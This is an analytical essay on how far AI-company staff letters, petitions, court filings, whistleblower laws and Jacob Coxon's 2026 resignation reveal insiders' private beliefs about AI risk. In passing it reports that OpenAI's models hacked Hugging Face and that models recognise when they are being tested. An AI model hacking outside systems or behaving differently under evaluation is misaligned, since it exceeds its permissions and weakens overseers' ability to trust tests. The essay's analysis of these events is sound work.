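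Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113 signers, 37 of whom worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These 37 are the most informative, because they contradicted their employers about a bill that was still awaiting the governor's decision. Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, risked much less, since Musk had already backed the bill.

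The signers wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", and gave biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as examples. This is more definite about timing than the June letter but milder about the harm, since it doesn't mention extinction. They also judged it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms. Outsiders can't easily check whether the testing is feasible, but some of the signers would have had to do it, so their opinion on this deserves some weight. The signers didn't describe what executives at the opposing companies thought. An executive could agree fully about the risks and still oppose the bill because she disliked its details or expected it to cost money. Newsom vetoed the bill.

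The campaigns of 2024 drew on one another. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of SB 1047, prepared for a hearing on 18 June, by quoting the letter that Kokotajlo and the others had published two weeks earlier. Kokotajlo and Saunders also signed the September statement. In April 2025 they, along with Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright from the June letter, were among twelve former OpenAI employees who tried to support Musk's lawsuit. Treating these as three separate groups of worried insiders would therefore count some people three times.

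The twelve asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a document in which people outside a lawsuit offer the judge information or arguments. All of them, including Campbell, gave their names. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them to the company. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) reports that they also recounted what Altman had told staff around 2020 about the nonprofit's control of the company. Other employees who were there could confirm or deny their account.

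One of the twelve, Todor Markov, went further in a three-page declaration, quoted at length in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). He wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements. He concluded that Altman was probably lying about other things too, including OpenAI's sincerity about its charter, which promised to put safety research first and avoid a dangerous race. Markov called the charter "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent".

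Of the collective statements of 2024 and 2025, this comes closest to an allegation about leaders' private attitudes, and it supports the sceptics' view. If Markov is right, OpenAI's leaders professed more concern than they felt in order to appeal to recruits, whom Sutskever also had in mind when he defended openness in 2016. But Markov inferred the insincerity from a different lie. In the passages Goldman quotes, he doesn't report hearing Altman or anyone else dismiss the danger. A chief executive could lie about a contract because the truth was embarrassing and still be afraid of AGI. The charter is also a set of promises about priorities, so breaking it is better evidence of what OpenAI put first than of what it believed.

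Markov had moved to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. He told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. His declaration therefore went against his own financial interest, though any Anthropic shares he held might have offset some of the loss.

Nobody tested the declaration in court, because Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and didn't help with the legal questions before her. That was a sensible reason for a judge at that stage, but the factual assertions were the valuable part for anyone trying to work out what OpenAI's leaders believed. Fortune reported that later that month another group, including several of the same people, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Because of the overlap, their letter adds little to the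 brief as evidence.

### Letters on military use

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse as well.

The list grew from just over 200 names on the evening of 26 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026) to 666 two days later (*Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns*, 2026). It had nearly 900 by the time Nolan published *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). To explain why numbers mattered, the signers wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in, a strategy that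 "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

This was an attempt to overcome preference falsification. An employee who privately objects may keep quiet because she thinks she is alone, and she can see from each new signature that she isn't. As with the letter demanding Altman's return, the early signatures are better evidence of conviction than the later ones.

Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that about half of the early signers withheld their names from the public. The organisers, who came from outside the companies, verified that all of these signers were current employees. Some took less risk than it seemed, because Altman told OpenAI's staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same lines as Anthropic, so an employee who signed that day was agreeing with her chief executive. Within hours of Anthropic's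 talks with the Pentagon collapsing, OpenAI made its own deal, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over it. Her resignation is much stronger evidence of how she ranked these issues than a signature would have been.

More than 100 Google employees working on AI also lobbied internally, writing to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, The Decoder reported. Dean then joined more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in a brief supporting Anthropic, which had sued the government for labelling it a "supply-chain risk". They signed in a personal capacity and called the label "an improper and arbitrary use of power" (quoted in Business Today, *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government*, 2026). They also argued, as their employers could have, that it would damage American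 competitiveness.

These letters concern surveillance and weapons that people would operate using AI that obeys them. Someone who doesn't believe AI could escape human control could still sign them, so they are almost no evidence about whether staff expect a catastrophe from loss of control. They are good evidence that hundreds of employees consider some limits on military use more important than a government contract. They also make it harder to argue, at least about staff, that fear of extinction crowds out attention to military AI, as Shoker did.

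### A petition the companies endorsed

The largest staff statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signers.

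Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI researcher who signed in 2026 therefore risked almost nothing, unlike the 15 who had supported SB 1047, and not signing may even have felt awkward in some teams. For the executives, the petition was another public warning, with the same commercial and political motives that make their other warnings hard to interpret.

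The signers wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The number of well-placed signers is good evidence that companies privately expect rapid automation. But that is a belief about how capable AI will be, and an executive who holds it may be excited by the prospect.

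It is harder to tell how much danger the signers expected, because the drafters left this vague. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the petition, writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that he thinks the drafters were vague on purpose and were right to be, since this let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. He quotes a complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. Soares suspected that a reader would take "emerging risks" to mean that summer's security failures, while many signers meant machines replacing people.

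*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of names from the petition's website, along with comments from seventy early signers. Though they signed the same text, their views differed widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace of AI development was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

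A signature alone would not distinguish Hadfield from Edwards-Appell. A reader can safely attribute to every signer only the mildest belief that would make the request reasonable, which here is roughly that a slowdown might one day be necessary. Readers can learn more about the signers who left comments, but only about 6% of the early signers did, and they probably had stronger feelings than the rest.

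A few also described their employers or their industry. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that most leaders in the industry see an "uncomfortably high probability" of things going very badly. Such a report could help settle the argument about sincerity, but Wolverton didn't explain how he knew this. He may have been repeating what he had read, since several of those leaders had said similar things in public.

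### What a share of the staff can show

A count of signatures means little without the number of people who could have signed. On the July petition's first evening, Andrew Trask used LinkedIn headcounts to calculate the shares of staff who had signed, which Mowshowitz reproduces. The table adds the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return and the military letter as it stood on 28 February 2026, with headcounts from Axios.

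| Statement | Signers | People who could have signed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's return, OpenAI | 745 | about 770 | 97% |
| Military use, OpenAI | 93 | fewer than 10,000 (an estimate) | at least 0.9% |
| Military use, all of Google's parent company | 573 | nearly 200,000 | 0.3% |
| Pacing, Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| Pacing, OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Pacing, Google, against DeepMind's headcount | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

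The percentage depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The 573 Google signers of the military letter made up about 0.3% of Google's staff, but if they had all worked at DeepMind, they would have made up about 5.6% of its staff. The figure for people who work on AI is probably in between. The 1.9% in the last row is too high for DeepMind alone, because some of the signers worked elsewhere in Google.

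It is tempting to read 3.3% as the share of OpenAI's staff who are worried. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the staff agree with a petition, that a fraction $s$ of those who agree sign it, and that nobody else does. The share who sign is then

$$q=f\times s$$

With $q$ at 3.3%, about 17% of the staff agree if one in five of those who agree signs, and everybody agrees if only one in thirty does. The share who signed therefore sets a minimum for agreement but barely limits how high it could be. Non-signers may disagree, be afraid, think the request too weak, or not have heard of it on the first day. *STATEMENT* (2026), from Congressman Gottheimer's office, mentions that the list had passed 1,300 by 4 August. Presumably few of the new signers had changed their minds within a week.

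Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. The share of staff who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, which could mean that the share who agreed was also three times as high. But the result would be the same if half the staff at each company agreed, and 20% of those who agreed signed at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Such a difference in willingness to sign is quite plausible, because Amodei had signed and Altman's name was not among the prominent signatories. Anthropic's employees are probably more worried on average, but this petition is weak evidence of that.

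The proportion of anonymous signers is a rough guide to how risky people thought signing was. It was almost half for the Right to Warn letter, about half for the military letter in its first days, and 24% (267 of the first 1,134) for the petition that the companies endorsed. The last figure is surprisingly high given that endorsement, and may reflect fear of strangers online or of a future employer more than fear of a current manager. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote that they feared people there would become less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they were right, later letters will have fewer signers or a larger share of anonymous ones, whatever people believe.

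### How legal protection changes the evidence

California's SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, these employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who trains models. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which meets part of the Right to Warn signers' second request.

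That list does not include newspapers or the public, so SB 53 would not have protected anyone for publishing the Right to Warn letter.

The European Union goes further in one respect. Its AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act or there is an imminent danger. But the directive covers only reports of lawbreaking, and the Right to Warn signers had complained that many of the risks they feared involved no lawbreaking. In May 2025 Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would fill part of this gap by protecting staff who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the conduct was legal. Companies could not require staff to waive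 this protection by contract.

Protecting employees who report their employer makes reporting less risky, so it should bring more reports, but each one should then be weaker evidence that the employee was deeply worried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without protection 2% of seriously alarmed employees and 0.1% of merely annoyed ones would report their employer in a given year. An alarmed employee is then 20 times as likely to report as an annoyed one. If protection raises the figures to 30% and 5%, an alarmed employee is only 6 times as likely to report.

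Legal protection also makes silence more informative. On the same numbers, and if people decide independently, a team of 20 alarmed employees has a 67% chance of filing no reports in a year without protection, and a less than 0.1% chance with it. For a team of 20 annoyed employees, the chances are 98% and 36%. So a safety team that files nothing under a good law is probably not alarmed, whereas its silence before the law was only weak evidence of that.

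A complaint to the attorney general is confidential, unlike an open letter, so outsiders can use such complaints as evidence only if they find out how many there were. Some employees who would once have written to a newspaper may now write to an official instead. From 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to produce an annual summary of employees' reports, anonymised and aggregated. The summaries should show whether the number of reports is rising, but probably not what any employee heard an executive say.

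## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026

Jacob Coxon published what staff have heard executives say in private, which official summaries will probably leave out. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon, who was 27, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of data. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the first post by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. The size of the audience was newer than the content. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that other people had said much the same before.

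### The claims in the thread

Coxon made several claims, and he was much better placed to know about some than others. The table uses the text reproduced by paddo and in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026).

| Coxon's claim | What it concerns | His basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly", and both are racing to build superintelligence that improves itself | Priorities | He had worked at both |
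| AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power | The future of the technology | He had seen how fast models improved, but this is a forecast |
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Belief | Conversations with colleagues |
| Many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private | A gap between public and private belief | What he had heard some of them say |
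| Anthropic understands the stakes, but thinks nobody else will act responsibly and so it must get there first | Belief and priorities | A few months at the company |
| The last stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (a workplace messaging app) | Who should decide | Political judgement |
| A solution may require a temporary ban on making models more capable | Policy | Political judgement |

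Coxon wrote that the fear among AI developers "is not a marketing stunt". This denial has almost no evidential value, because someone running a marketing stunt would also make it. His next sentence is more valuable evidence. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately".

Coxon directly claims that the danger is being understated. Unlike most letters about frightened colleagues, Coxon's could therefore help, in principle, to distinguish a sincere company from one that plays the danger down.

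### How wide is the gap between press and private talk?

Coxon didn't name the executives, quote them, or give a private estimate that readers could compare with a published one. The day after his thread, he told Mills that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" as expecting the potential for human extinction. If so, they are not hiding the existence of the danger. They may have given a higher probability or an earlier date in private, which would mean their public statements understate the danger. But they may only have expressed the same opinion with more feeling, as most people do in private.

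The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which first ran in *The New York Times*, also reported that people inside AI companies were increasingly talking about doomsday. Samuel Marks, a researcher who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that concern generally rises with seniority. Both accounts support the claim that private fear is common, but they don't show that executives conceal it from the public.

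Coxon later gave a reason to be cautious about what executives tell their staff. On 9 November he spoke to about 200 people at Stanford University, in a conversation with the political scientist Rob Reich. Grayson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that he said the leading developers want to go as fast as possible and give only "lip service to slowing down", to appease employees who might otherwise leave in large numbers.

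This doesn't contradict what he wrote in September. An executive can be more afraid than she admits and also less willing to slow down than she pretends. But the motive he described could weaken his earlier evidence. If executives talk reassuringly about slowing down to keep worried researchers, they may express fear to those researchers for the same reason. A researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone would probably rather work for someone who shares the worry than for someone who dismisses it.

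How much Coxon's report should change a reader's view depends on how likely a departing researcher would be to make it under each hypothesis. In an example with invented numbers, a reader starts with the same odds as in the earlier example of a resignation letter (40% that the company overstates, 40% that it is sincere and 20% that it understates). In the first version, the chance of such a report is 5% if the company overstates, 20% if it is sincere and 50% if it understates. In the second, frightened staff often mistake a difference in tone for a difference in belief, which raises the chance at a sincere company to 40%. In the third, executives at a company that overstates also often act frightened in front of staff, which raises the chance there to 30%, while the chance at a sincere company stays at 40%.

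| Hypothesis | Before the report | After, if staff judge the gap well | After, if they often mistake tone for belief | After, if executives also act frightened for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstatement | 40% | 10% | 7% | 32% |
| Sincere statement | 40% | 40% | 57% | 42% |
| Understatement | 20% | 50% | 36% | 26% |

The second version seems closest to the truth. People talk differently to colleagues and reporters, so some confusion between tone and belief is likely. Acting frightened is a less convincing explanation because Coxon was describing senior researchers as well as executives, and researchers have less reason than executives to manage their colleagues' feelings. His report therefore makes understatement more likely than it was before, though sincerity is still more likely. A dated private estimate from a named executive would be stronger evidence than the whole thread.

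### What it cost him to leave

Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay six months before any of their stock vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had equity in OpenAI.

Coxon resigned two months before his first shares would have vested, which makes the sacrifice more informative than if he had been years away from vesting. Someone who cared mainly about money would have kept quiet until November, collected the shares and then published the same seven posts. Mills noted that other researchers who had resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had done so after years of work and presumably after their shares vested.

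Coxon may have had less flattering reasons for not waiting. He may simply have disliked the job. He may also have seen that leaving without shares would make him more persuasive, since critics could not accuse him of trying to raise the value of his own Anthropic stock. But someone who gives up shares to gain credibility must badly want people to believe the message. That still suggests conviction, though campaigners who believe their message may also exaggerate it.

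His OpenAI equity weakens the inference, because a man with valuable shares in one AI company can more easily afford to give up shares in another. It also leaves open a version of the marketing objection that his departure from Anthropic would otherwise have answered. He might profit if his warnings inflated OpenAI's market value, although, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* pointed out, he would not profit if they inflated Anthropic's.

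Raising the value of his OpenAI shares is an unlikely motive. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave up Anthropic shares worth $500,000 and held OpenAI shares worth $2 million. His thread would have had to raise OpenAI's value by 25% for him to break even. That is an increase of about $213 billion on the $852 billion valuation AP gave in May 2026. Seven posts were unlikely to have that effect, especially as one accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

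Either of his proposals would probably have made his OpenAI shares less valuable, because investors value the company largely for the better models they expect it to build. In September he suggested a temporary ban on improving models. At Stanford, Grayson reported, he wanted governments to limit training to 5% of the computing power used for AI, with an international agency checking what chips were doing. His call for a ban is thus a statement against interest, though a mild one if he thought Congress was unlikely to listen. The fact that he kept the shares is poor evidence that he didn't believe his own warning, as it would be for any employee.

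Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence of what he believed, but it doesn't make him a better judge of what executives meant. How well he could judge that depends on how much he was in a position to hear.

### Four months, six weeks or three years

In his first post, Coxon wrote that he had spent three years doing pretraining research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". The total is accurate, but a hurried reader could think he had spent a long time at each. Critics replied that he had been at Anthropic for only six weeks. paddo says he stayed four months but also repeats a *Daily Caller* report that he joined in July 2026.

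These figures can't all be right. Someone who started on 1 July would have been there for ten weeks by 8 September, while a four-month stay means a start in early May. A July start would also mean that his shares would have vested in January 2027, about four months after he left, rather than in November.

Four months is the best-supported figure for how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He gave it himself, on the record, when Anthropic could have checked its files and publicly corrected him. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained of "lies about how long he worked at Anthropic" and suspected that they came from an inaccurate AI-written profile. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI companies, thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, so he had no reason to improve Coxon's credentials. Coxon did have a reason to prefer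 the longer figure, which makes him look better informed and closer to receiving his shares. A contract or payslip would be stronger evidence.

The dispute matters less than the people arguing about it seem to think. Whichever figure is right, Coxon had no vested Anthropic shares and had spent well over two years at OpenAI. Marcus called it absurd to describe someone with that record as an entry-level employee. If Coxon learned most of what he knew about executives' private fears while he was at OpenAI, the length of his time at Anthropic would hardly affect that knowledge.

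Coxon's four months at Anthropic affect his claim that the company understands the stakes but feels compelled to win. A newcomer can learn a company's view of itself in that time, especially if the company discusses it constantly. He is less likely to learn how its executives behave when safety conflicts with a launch date, because that may not happen while he is there, or may happen in a meeting he doesn't attend. Coxon was also a pretraining researcher, not a member of the alignment staff, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) places him on the pretraining team until the day he left. That job gave him a good view of how quickly models were improving, but colleagues who worked on safeguards would have known more about that work.

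Mills's headline called Coxon a whistleblower, but he told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to "skip steps in the oversight process" in the future. He also described "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

The admission made his story less dramatic on a day when reporters would have welcomed a scandal, so it is a reason to trust him on other points. It also shows that he thought racing towards AI that can improve itself was irresponsible even when the company followed its own rules. Unlike Murati at OpenAI, he did not report a skipped test or a hidden result. A reader who agrees with Anthropic that a careful developer should stay in the lead could accept every fact Coxon reported and still reject his conclusion. The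 thread therefore adds little evidence about Anthropic's priorities beyond what the company says about itself.

### Did the warning serve the share sale?

Coxon resigned as Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, remarked that alarm about AI had returned just as these sales were imminent and the companies' products were taking off. Fortune (2026) reported that sceptics have long seen the companies' talk of danger as a way of making their products seem all-powerful. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story the industry itself has imposed.

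The timing is suspicious only if the warnings would have been rarer without the share sales. Benthall himself noted that the fear is old and helped motivate many founders of AI companies. OpenAI's emails of 2015 and 2016 support this. By September 2026 AI companies had been close to one commercial milestone or another for years, so almost any resignation would have fallen near one that a sceptic could cite.

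The thread was also poor promotion for Anthropic. An investor might like to read that the company's systems will soon "revolutionize any field overnight", but not that the company is acting irresponsibly, that its staff think it might kill them, and that the government may need to ban the work that makes it valuable. According to paddo, Anthropic's first official response was to tell CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, which is the kind of statement companies tend to make to reassure people. Five days later, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, so the company was willing to accept the warning once it was public. Even if the company also made use of the warning, that would not show it had arranged it.

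Marcus presents a better version of the objection. He argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more every time someone says that AI will kill us all. He doesn't accuse Coxon of lying or of working for Anthropic's benefit. His argument could be true even if everyone giving the warnings is sincere, so it doesn't affect the evidence about what they believe.

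Coxon attributes his opponents' statements to financial interest, as sceptics do with those of the AI companies. At Stanford he said that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and David Sacks "only say things that benefit their stock price". But both men may well believe that the danger is exaggerated, just as Amodei may well believe that it is serious.

### The press arrangements

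Some critics focused on how the news came out. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's first post, *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting him, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared his thread within 15 minutes. paddo thinks this was an ordinary press embargo, in which a source gives a journalist a story early on condition that it appears at an agreed time. An embargo is enough to explain the article's timing, and it might also explain how quickly the three accounts shared the thread, if someone had told them about it in advance.

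A more serious allegation followed on 24 September. The media company Pirate Wires posted that DEY., a public relations firm representing many prominent advocates of AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any third party. A user of the Free Republic forum copied the post there (SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*). According to the post, an unnamed source with direct knowledge said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance, for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

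All of this depends on unnamed sources. If Coxon turned to the firm after reporters began calling him, his denial may have been true when he made it. If the firm helped plan the announcement and he then denied it, he misled people about his own conduct. Readers should then trust him less about unrecorded conversations with people he doesn't name, because that part of his evidence depends most on his word.

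The firm's reported clients want governments to restrict AI, so even the worst version of the accusation would suggest that Coxon was part of a political campaign, not that he was promoting Anthropic. He has been open about wanting to run such a campaign. After the Stanford event, he told Grayson, "I think people need to start publicly freaking out more." This view gives him a motive to choose the most alarming accurate description of what he heard, and perhaps sometimes a less accurate one. Marcus mentions another accusation, that Coxon was a Democratic operative, and says its author offered no real evidence.

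### A good witness and a poor expert

Marcus offers the most useful reading of the thread, separating what Coxon was in a position to report from what lay outside his expertise. After about three years at the two companies, Coxon could presumably describe thinking that was common but not universal there. Marcus found the posts about Coxon's colleagues' state of mind the most important, and concluded that at least some companies really believe what they say about the danger. He was also alarmed that many people there had found ways to justify carrying on.

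Marcus questions whether the belief is correct. He sees little reason to think that AI researchers understand how the world works outside their technical specialty. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, he writes, somebody would still have to explain how that would kill every human, and he had never seen a sophisticated explanation. He thinks people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work. As far as Marcus knew, Coxon had not spelled out an argument.

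Benthall has a related complaint. He defines risk as

$$R = H \times E \times V$$

where $H$ is the probability of a hazard, $E$ is the value of what is exposed to it, and $V$ is how vulnerable that is to the hazard. Warnings of extinction put a gigantic number in for $E$, namely all human life from some point in the next decade onwards. But the hazard they name is "AI", which Benthall considers far too vague a term for so serious a claim. If nobody can say what the hazard is, multiplying it by an enormous $E$ produces alarm but not an estimate.

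In November Coxon was more specific, naming biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and nanotechnology engineered by AI. He argued that attacking is easier than defending in biological warfare, so even someone with a "dumb model" could harm someone with a smarter one. He partly identifies a hazard but does not answer Marcus, because a terrible epidemic is still very different from human extinction, and three years of pretraining research don't qualify anyone to say how a pandemic would unfold.

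Marcus's division leaves out what Coxon reported about the models themselves, which he could observe through his work. He told Mills that models know when developers are testing them and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He was well placed to observe this, and other researchers can check it. It supports the narrower claim that developers are finding their systems harder to monitor. The prediction that everyone will die by 2030 goes far beyond that claim, and Coxon's experience supports only the first part of the argument for it.

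In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Nathan Hamiel (2026) called the prediction of extinction "absolutely preposterous" and wrote that Coxon had been "huffing the fumes" of the industry. Hamiel may be right about the prediction, but his explanation requires people inside the companies to believe it, since Coxon could not otherwise have picked up the belief from them. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the fear is an advertising trick, unless cynical executives have deceived their own researchers. Coxon, however, said that executives were more frightened than they sounded.

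### Congress, and Coxon's doubts about his effect

Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the thread "scary as hell", according to paddo. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had already been drafting the bill. Sanders argued that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity", Fortune reported.

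Sanders used AI developers' belief that their product is dangerous as evidence that it is, which Marcus warns against. But the belief might justify some regulation even if it is mistaken. A company that keeps developing a product it thinks could kill everyone has shown how much risk it is willing to impose on other people. A legislator can object to that without settling whether the risk is 10% or zero.

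Critics also asked what the resignation was for. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon had failed to say what people should do. This was a little unfair, since he had suggested a temporary ban, though he gave no details of how one would work until later. Chat GPT Is Eating the World asked whether he would have done more good by staying at Anthropic and raising his concerns internally. By November Coxon himself was disappointed with the results, and said at Stanford, "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind." He also thought that protests aimed at companies achieved less than organising at the national level, which suggests that he did not see staying at Anthropic as the better choice.

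When Reich asked for career advice, Coxon said that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the work of improving itself. "After that, it's all politics for all of us," he said. This advice is hard to reconcile with his accusation that those companies are gambling with everyone's lives, although he also called alignment the most pressing scientific field and may have wanted students to go there to work on it. If new researchers are still making useful technical contributions at the end of 2027, Coxon will have been wrong about the speed of AI, even if he was right about his colleagues' fears.

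## Current staff who agreed with the warning and stayed

Readers at first had only Coxon's word that the people building AI privately feared it. Within two days, several people who still worked at Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly backed him. Hubinger was among the quickest, posting 83 minutes after the part of Coxon's thread he quoted, according to the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He added that Anthropic "is trying its best".

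The table lists the main replies. Zeteo collected the posts by Hubinger, Anna Wang, Drake Thomas and Jason Wolfe. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) includes Samuel Marks's thread. Lichtenberg includes Joe Benton's comment, and paddo quotes Pachocki and Amodei.

| Who | Job | On the danger | On what colleagues think |
|---|---|---|---|
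| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Above 10% within a decade; no plan yet for superintelligence, and "not clearly on track to" have one | "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" |
| Samuel Marks | Leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team | No reliable way to align AI, only methods that "nudge" it towards better behaviour | Developers believe AI could cause extinction, and senior staff worry most |
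| Joe Benton | Safety researcher at Anthropic | | Coxon's account is "broadly accurate" |
| Anna Wang | Technical staff at Anthropic, earlier at Google DeepMind | No viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself | Coxon's view is common among peers |
| Drake Thomas | Technical staff at Anthropic | Scared, and would give up all his equity for slightly better odds | Many across the industry would do the same |
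| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist of OpenAI | The time "calls for extreme caution" | |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff at OpenAI | No figure for literal extinction; the pace is "frankly terrifying" | |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Agrees with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" | |

The replies from Anthropic are blunter than those from OpenAI. At OpenAI, Pachocki didn't mention extinction, and Wolfe declined to estimate its likelihood, though he thought humanity would need luck to avoid the various ways AI could go badly. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff also wrote that the companies should slow down, according to paddo. The difference fits Coxon's earlier claim that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Colleagues therefore confirmed his account of Anthropic much more fully than anyone confirmed a similar fear at OpenAI.

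The claims they agreed to also differed. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall asked what outcome could be similarly bad. The phrase could include a permanent dictatorship in which nobody dies, whereas Hubinger's "kill all humans" refers only to extinction. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works at neither company, gives Hubinger credit for this, although Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

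Coxon had also claimed that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Nobody in the table clearly confirmed that. Hubinger quoted the post containing the claim and wrote that "Jacob is correct here", but then discussed only the belief itself.

### Why the word of someone who stays is worth having

Stanciuc pointed out that Hubinger was describing the state of work for which he was responsible, and that his post was neither a leak nor a disgruntled exit. A person who resigns may be angry and needs to justify leaving, whereas Hubinger had no departure to justify. He was also publicly making an admission most people would find awkward, that he helps to build something he thinks might kill everyone.

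Staff who stayed are open to a suspicion of financial motive that Coxon had partly escaped by giving up his Anthropic shares. Hubinger and his colleagues presumably still had theirs, weeks before the company planned to sell stock to the public. If talk of doom raises the value of an AI company, they stood to gain from it. But the statement about having no plan is hard to explain as a sales pitch. Anthropic's main claim over its rivals is that it is more careful, and its own head of alignment research was saying that it had not yet found a solution. Zeteo asked, unkindly, whether it was his job to produce that plan.

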